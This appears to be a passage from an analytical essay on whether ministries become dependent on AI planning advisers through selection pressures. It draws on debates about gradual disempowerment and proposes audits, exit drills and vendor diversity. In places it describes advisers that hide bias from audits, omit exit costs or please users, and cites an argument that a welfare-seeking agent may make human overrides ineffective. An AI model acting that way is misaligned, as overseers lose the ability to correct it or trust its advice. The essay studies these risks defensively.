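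The Navy could return to celestial navigation fairly easily because textbooks still explained the method, the government still published the almanacs it requires, and merchant officers had gone on learning it. The stars it relied on had not changed either. But a ministry that wanted to plan by hand again would first have to convert its stock records back, and might find that no other institution had kept up the skill.

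Restoring the training course after more than fifteen years gave the Navy a partial fallback. The Navy still used GPS as its normal method, and the course does not show that a fleet could fight well without GPS.

Still, it acted before a disaster forced it to. Sextant lessons don't make a ship faster or more accurate on an ordinary day, so a score based on everyday results would have counted against them. The argument about AI advisers assumes that officials will not pay for a fallback like this, but in this case they did.

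## Whether aligned advisers or better selection rules would prevent it

An aligned AI adviser could warn its ministry about depending on it, much as US naval officers warned about depending on GPS. It would notice that the ministry's planners were retiring, estimate what it would take to stop using the AI, and tell the minister. If so, a state could drift into dependence only if its advisers were misaligned.

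### Why an aligned adviser would not speak up

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on 31 March 2021, describes a future in which the boards of automated companies can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity. In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not discuss this openly with the board. He objected that even if competition had trapped every firm, each executive would have reason to explain the trap and ask for help getting out. He concluded that the systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they could do something much better for their owners and did not.

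Critch replied that by then the board would have told the automated executive to go faster. At first the board and the executive meet regularly so the board can correct the executive's course, but the meetings slow the company down. The executive may warn that fewer meetings will make its decisions match the board's wishes less closely, and the board answers, in Critch's words, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach a deal. Critch therefore saw the problem as a failure of bargaining between companies, and thought one more researcher would do more good working on that than on aligning each system with its owner.

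The dispute was partly about the word "aligned". Christiano considered a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they want a central example of misalignment. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought such a system could be largely aligned. Another participant suggested that the answer depends on how much work the meetings take. If one team can hold them in a couple of days, a system that needs them is only slightly misaligned. If they take a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The ministry's equivalent of these meetings is a timed exercise with the software off, which takes fairly little work. A ministry that heard the warning and still skipped the exercise would be making an ordinary mistake that no rival had forced it to make.

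Christiano also doubted that people lose much to competitors by holding on to what they value. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99 per cent of their income and one owner reinvested 95 per cent, that owner's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives an even smaller loss, about 31 per cent. Similarly, a country that spends 1 per cent of its planning budget on a fallback is very unlikely to lose a war because of it. The argument is less reassuring about advisers, because an adviser that scores slightly lower can lose its whole contract rather than a small part of its income.

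Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, argued that advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe would warn the leaders of the major powers, who are few enough to strike a bargain and strong enough to impose it on companies. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century.

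Shulman's argument gets much of its force from the size of the danger. Leaders have every reason to act on a warning that they and everyone else will die, but they can much more easily delay acting on a warning that the ministry may be unable to plan a deployment without AI in eight years.

### Selection against warnings

Even if Christiano is right, the argument about advisers still holds in its modest form, because it assumes that advisers lack intent, not that they are faithful. An adviser that habitually recommends software and never mentions the exit cost has no intent in the sense used here, but it serves the ministry badly. Dependence would then require advisers to be less than faithful, which is a much weaker condition than scheming. The fact that the models overestimated the pay of AI jobs suggests that this condition is easy to meet.

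But suppose some of the ministry's advisers are faithful. One recommends connecting the depots but adds that the ministry should keep ten planners, or it won't be able to leave later. A rival recommends the connection without mentioning planners. Their plans do equally well in exercises. The officers may find the first adviser tiresome, and the finance office may resent the ten salaries. If either reaction lowers the first adviser's score, the ministry drops the adviser that warned it. Critch's board at least hears the warning before overruling it, but this ministry receives fewer warnings over time.

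All this assumes that warnings lower an adviser's score, or earn no credit while something else counts against the adviser. Officials who valued candour might prefer the first adviser. Scoring advisers on accuracy would not protect it at early renewals, because nobody can check in year one whether a forecast about year eight is right. Scoring them on user satisfaction could do harm. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that tuning AI to please its users can make it overly agreeable. No known study has tested whether officials mark down advisers that warn them about dependence, so this reply to Christiano is only plausible.

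Selection can also favor honest mistakes. Suppose connecting the depots brings benefits worth 8, but the ministry will one day have to disconnect them at a cost of 10. Three honest advisers estimate that cost at 6, 10 and 14, so only the first recommends connecting. If the advisers are scored on the benefit but not the cost, the first wins even though none of them misled anyone, and its successors may inherit its tendency to underestimate exit costs. To prevent this, advisers would have to be good at forecasting exit costs as well as honest about them.

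A participant in the 2021 discussion described a similar failure in war, in which commanders trust honest AI systems to handle threats and counter-threats because the systems have done well at other work. The systems handle these badly, and their commitments start a conflict that nobody wanted. Shulman answered that AI powerful enough to be given such a role should also be able to forecast the risk. That may be true of war, which people have written about for centuries, but a model might know little about something as local as a ministry losing its last planners unless somebody supplied the staffing records.

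### Whom the adviser serves

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, debated *Gradual Disempowerment* with its defenders after the paper appeared in 2025. He expected people with wise, aligned AI to ask it where different ways of governing would lead, and to reject any that would leave people without power. He thought this would work without leaders coordinating, because each would want to keep their own position.

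Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's lead authors, thought this overstated how much freedom leaders have. In his view, a prime minister serves the needs of the state, tries not to harm citizens too flagrantly, pursues personal aims and gives way to pressure, often without noticing which of these is driving a decision. Kulveit also doubted that anyone is seriously trying to align AI with individuals. He imagined an AI system that politely tells its user the government needs massive reform, then explains that its government-aligned overseers would not let it help.

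The ministry's adviser has a similar problem, because the planning office, the minister and the state want different things. The office wants good plans this year. A minister who expects to leave in two years gains little from planners whose value will only show in eight years. Only an adviser that served the state's long-term interests would keep urging the ministry to develop such planners, but the officers who score the adviser work in the planning office.

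Another defender of the paper proposed a simple model in which two teams, each made up of people and an AI, compete for a week and the more powerful one survives. The first team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The second gives the same order but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

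Greenblatt questioned why the winner should take everything, and thought the second team would lose little if alignment were already solved. Otherwise, the team would have to stop to work on it. Suppose the team is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and stops for one month. It then wins one time in three instead of one time in two. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the team ends up both ahead and in control one time in six. Those are poor odds, but Greenblatt argued that the team suffers this setback only once, while the paper's defenders seemed to expect the setbacks to continue.

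For ministries, converting the stock records into a format that people can read is mostly a one-time expense, but keeping planners in practice costs money every year, and any budget could cut that funding. Greenblatt's optimism therefore applies more to records than to skills.

Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, accepts part of the objection. He calls gradual disempowerment perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem, and credits Greenblatt and others with the point that agents aligned to a person or organisation will eventually start working on it themselves. But an adviser able to solve the problem might arrive after the ministry's last experienced planner has left, though a sufficiently good one could perhaps help train new planners.

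*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competition, a single AI agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could leave people with authority in name only. The paper treats human override as a setback for the agent whatever its goal is, so it may be rational for an agent that cares about welfare to make overrides ineffective. An adviser that did so for this reason would be protecting its own role, which counts as intent in the sense used here, so this is a separate route to a similar outcome. If the paper is right, an adviser's goal would also have to include leaving officials able to overrule it.

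### If the advice is better

Officials might also ignore a warning about dependence because AI does the work better than people do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that aligned AI could be much better on all three counts, and that refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". By this reasoning, relying on AI for planning is no worse for a ministry than relying on electricity is for a hospital.

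*Gradual Disempowerment*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example that supports the objection, perhaps more than the organisation intended. Corporate boards reject their AI systems' advice, and their companies' share prices plummet because the AI had a far better strategy. These boards have lost only the freedom to choose a worse strategy, and their shareholders might welcome that loss.

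Sometimes officials choose dependence knowingly. They consider how hard it would be to stop relying on AI advisers, decide that the better plans are worth it, and would decide the same way again. In this case the comparison with electricity holds, and the objection succeeds. A government that dismisses its human planners on these terms has knowingly given up their skills in return for better plans, much as it gave up horses for something it preferred.

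In other cases officials regret adopting the AI. They can see that it serves them badly, perhaps because the vendor has raised its price or an enemy has learned to cut the network, but the ministry is locked in. They can still start training human planners, bargain with the vendor and warn other ministries. Adopting the AI may have been a mistake even if it was good at the time, since officials may have overlooked a drawback they could have taken into account.

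Dependence on AI advisers can impair the judgement that officials would need to see that it was a mistake. A ministry may well ask its AI adviser whether it still needs human planners, and may have nobody left who is able to judge the answer. Dependence on electricity does not have this effect, because a power failure is obvious and a hospital does not rely on its power supply for advice about whether to buy a generator.

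*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how dependence could develop with an AI system that can only talk. The system's influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it, and its answers determine how quickly that happens. Accurate advice could have this effect too. An officer who checks 100 plans and finds one mistake has a sensible reason to check fewer of the next 100, but will then be less practised at spotting mistakes when the plans get worse.

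The objection from merit therefore holds when officials choose to depend on AI advisers and can still assess that dependence. To defend a particular ministry's dependence this way, someone would have to show that its officials could still recognise bad advice, and asking whether they are satisfied would not show that.

Critics have also asked how good human institutions were to begin with. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' framework needs today's institutions to be aligned well enough to keep correcting their own mistakes, and that if this is misjudged, everything that follows would need re-examining. If the ministry's sixty planners used to produce bad plans and ignore complaints, the fallback it lost was worth less than it looks. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which the process starts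 with human inefficiency, which leads people to delegate more to AI. Their abilities then atrophy, and resistance becomes increasingly hard. On that account, poor institutions would be more likely to become dependent, even though they had less to lose.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička's August 2026 paper criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. It examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023.

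Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of regulation and social protection may soften the effects of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both AI and what people say about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment is therefore less likely than several different paths. The paper's title refers to the possibility that people who expect AI to transform society will act early enough to change or stop its development.

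This is a good objection to any claim that states are bound to become dependent. It has less force against the modest claim that they could, because a ministry's contract renewals are a poor target for protest. When planning staff fall from sixty to fifteen over eight years, partly through retirement, few people lose a job and almost nobody outside the ministry notices. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest interrupted it; the ministry might have lost its planners by then.

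Organised interests could also increase dependence on AI. Jedlička describes a possible "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers, service firms and infrastructure providers whose livelihoods depend on AI and who would defend its spread. It would include the staff who maintain the ministry's planning software. The score doesn't account for them, but they would make it harder for the ministry to give up the software.

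Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* are not known to have replied to Jedlička, but the paper had answered part of the criticism in advance. It argues that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on influencing governments and public opinion. It adds that states could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks this argument gives conflict too little attention. Neither side offers a way to estimate how often resistance would succeed.

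### Auditing the advice and correcting the score

A ministry that cannot count on warnings or protests could change how it selects advisers. The argument that selection leads to dependence needs all five premises, so the ministry could stop that process by making any one of them false. But if it dealt only with variation, performance, retention or carry-over, it could still become dependent because AI is useful. Making it easier to stop using an adviser is the only remedy that addresses both causes.

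To deal with variation among its advisers, the ministry could audit them with paired questions that swap the AI label between options, and keep only the advisers that lean very little towards AI. No government is known to do this. The closest real measure is the Pentagon's plan to make "objectivity" benchmarks a criterion for buying models, and nothing published suggests that these benchmarks cover a leaning towards AI. Writing 200 cases for the test would take 100 days of work if each took an expert half a day, and the ministry would have to keep replacing cases that vendors had seen.

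Punishing advisers for what an audit finds can backfire. Lo and Zhao show that a penalty favours genuine compliance only if it is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, systems still benefit from openly breaking the rule. If it is too large, compliant systems lose so much from being wrongly penalised that systems that only appear compliant, or that escape evaluation, do better.

Suppose a faithful adviser scores 100 and an adviser openly biased towards AI scores 105. A third adviser is biased only where the audit cannot detect it, so it is never flagged, but hiding the bias lowers its score to 98. The audit flags the openly biased adviser in 60 per cent of reviews and wrongly flags the faithful one in 10 per cent. With a penalty of 15 points per flag, the faithful adviser wins, averaging 98.5 to the openly biased adviser's 96. With a penalty of 5 the openly biased adviser wins,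 and with a penalty of 30 the one with hidden bias does. If the audit wrongly flagged the faithful adviser in 30 per cent of reviews, no penalty would put it first. A ministry should therefore improve its audit's accuracy before raising the penalty.

Even an accurate audit would miss an adviser that treats AI and human options alike but leaves the exit cost out of both. To fix this, the ministry has to change how it judges performance. It could keep a comparison group of planners who work without AI, on records they can read, so that officials could see whether AI was improving or the human planners were getting worse. The British trials that compared Copilot users with other staff did something similar for a few months, but a ministry would need a permanent group.

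If a plan takes 30 hours by hand and 10 with AI, a ministry that writes ten of its 100 yearly plans by hand needs 1,200 hours a year instead of 1,000. The group that plans by hand also stays in practice, so it is partly a fallback. But a budget holder who has forgotten why the group exists could close it as wasteful, because its planners look more expensive each time the AI improves.

The ministry could also charge the exit cost against each recommendation, but it would be hard to estimate how likely the ministry is to have to leave. Suppose a connection brings a benefit of 5 a year and would cost 40 to undo. If the chance of having to undo it is 5 per cent a year, the yearly charge is 2 and the connection is worth making, but at 20 per cent the charge is 8 and it is not. Officials who want the connection, or a vendor who supplies the estimate, can justify it by choosing the lower probability.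 Someone outside the office should set the probability and publish it before the advisers make their recommendations.

### Changing who judges, and when

The choice of which AI adviser to keep is easier to correct if the people who renew the contract do not use the system. They have not built their working day around it or gradually stopped questioning its answers. National audit offices, such as Britain's, already examine government programmes from outside, though they don't usually decide which contracts a ministry renews. Outside judges would know less about moving a brigade, take longer and need clearance to see military plans.

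The auditors could also end up relying on the same AI as the planning office. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human review of AI decisions may itself depend on more AI. If the auditors used the office's model to summarise its results, they would share many of the model's blind spots. They might also judge the office by usage figures, which are easy to check from outside but reward use rather than good planning. At least some of the auditors would have to be retired planners or officers from an allied army, who can assess a plan without AI.

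The ministry could instead reserve one contract in four for the adviser that recommends the least integration, as long as it meets a minimum standard. Advice to integrate could then never take over completely, and officials would keep hearing the case against connecting the next depot. However, the reserved adviser might score lower than its competitors. Vendors might also compete for the reserved contract by building an adviser that opposes everything, which officials would soon learn to ignore. Another option is to rotate advisers between offices, but this failed in the one realistic simulation that tested it.

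To limit carry-over, the ministry could evaluate each successor as if it were adopting AI for the first time. It would test the new model without the old prompts and playbooks, have people write the requirements, and restore only the instructions that still seemed useful. Some governments do not want to take the time to do this. The Pentagon wants to be able to field a new model within 30 days of its release, and a 60-day test would miss that target.

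A single test at launch would also miss part of the problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* argues that later conversations change what such a test measures. On the first day, officers question every recommendation, and no single answer can do much harm. Six months later, they may accept nearly all of them. The ministry would have to repeat the evaluation and include the officers in it, for instance by putting a few flawed plans into an exercise and counting how many they catch. If that number fell from eight in ten to three in ten, the ministry should worry even if the model had not changed.

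### Keeping a way out

Exit drills, preserved skills and portable data all make it easier to stop relying on an AI adviser. In an exit drill, the ministry switches the software off and produces a deployment plan within the three days a crisis would allow. The main drawback is slower work during the drill. Drills fail when they become a formality. If everyone knows the date, staff can have the AI write the plan the week before, and a commander who fears a bad result can set an easier task. An unannounced drill, marked by outsiders to a fixed standard, would be harder to fake, though the ministry could not safely hold one during a real emergency.

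Preserving skills requires a steady supply of recruits. With fifteen planners who each stay for twenty years, the ministry needs fewer than one recruit a year, which is too few to justify a training course. Several ministries or allied countries could share a course. Recruits would also need real planning to do, which the comparison group could give them.

Governments have done the most to make data portable. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which told federal agencies to guard against vendor lock-in when buying AI, including by ensuring they can move data and models to another supplier. The Pentagon likewise calls for modular systems in its strategy. Such terms can make a contract more expensive, because the vendor gives up some of its advantage at renewal. They also depend on enforcement. Vendors' $1 offers to federal agencies began four months after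 the memorandum, and the Government Accountability Office did not rule on whether they create lock-in.

These rules also focus on switching suppliers. A file that four AI systems can read may still be useless to a planner with only a map and a telephone. To work without AI, the ministry would need a version of its stock records that people can read, and staff would have to keep it up to date and use it in drills.

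Governments get better exit terms if they negotiate before they depend on the system. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar argument on a far larger scale. It recommends tracking how much AI systems still need people for labour, chips and electricity, preserving people's ability to make AI worse off if bargaining fails, and committing AI to future terms while people can still halt the transition to more independent systems. The paper treats AI itself as the other party, whereas the ministry bargains with a company, but the point about timing applies to both. A vendor that wants its first government contract will agree to help with an exit more readily than one whose software alone can read the stock records.

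### Buying from several vendors

The Pentagon responded to its trouble with Claude by authorising more suppliers, and its move to other models showed that this can work. A ministry with four vendors can drop one that raises its prices, goes bankrupt or refuses a use the government wants. But it has to manage more contracts, run more security checks and evaluate more models. Having four vendors also protects it less if their products run on the same cloud service or build on the same underlying model.

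Having several vendors makes AI outages rarer, but it does not help a ministry work without AI when one happens. Suppose each vendor's system is down on one day in 100, independently of the others, and a network failure takes them all down on one day in 500. With one vendor, the ministry has no AI on about one day in 83. With four, it has none on about one day in 500, almost always because of the network, and on those days it needs human planners as much as it would with one vendor.

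Using four vendors could even deepen the dependence. AI would be unavailable about one-sixth as often, so officials would have fewer occasions to notice that they could not plan without it, and a weaker case for paying people who could. If they counted the vendors as their fallback, they might dismiss their last human planners. A ministry that buys from several vendors should therefore hold its exit drills with every vendor's AI switched off.
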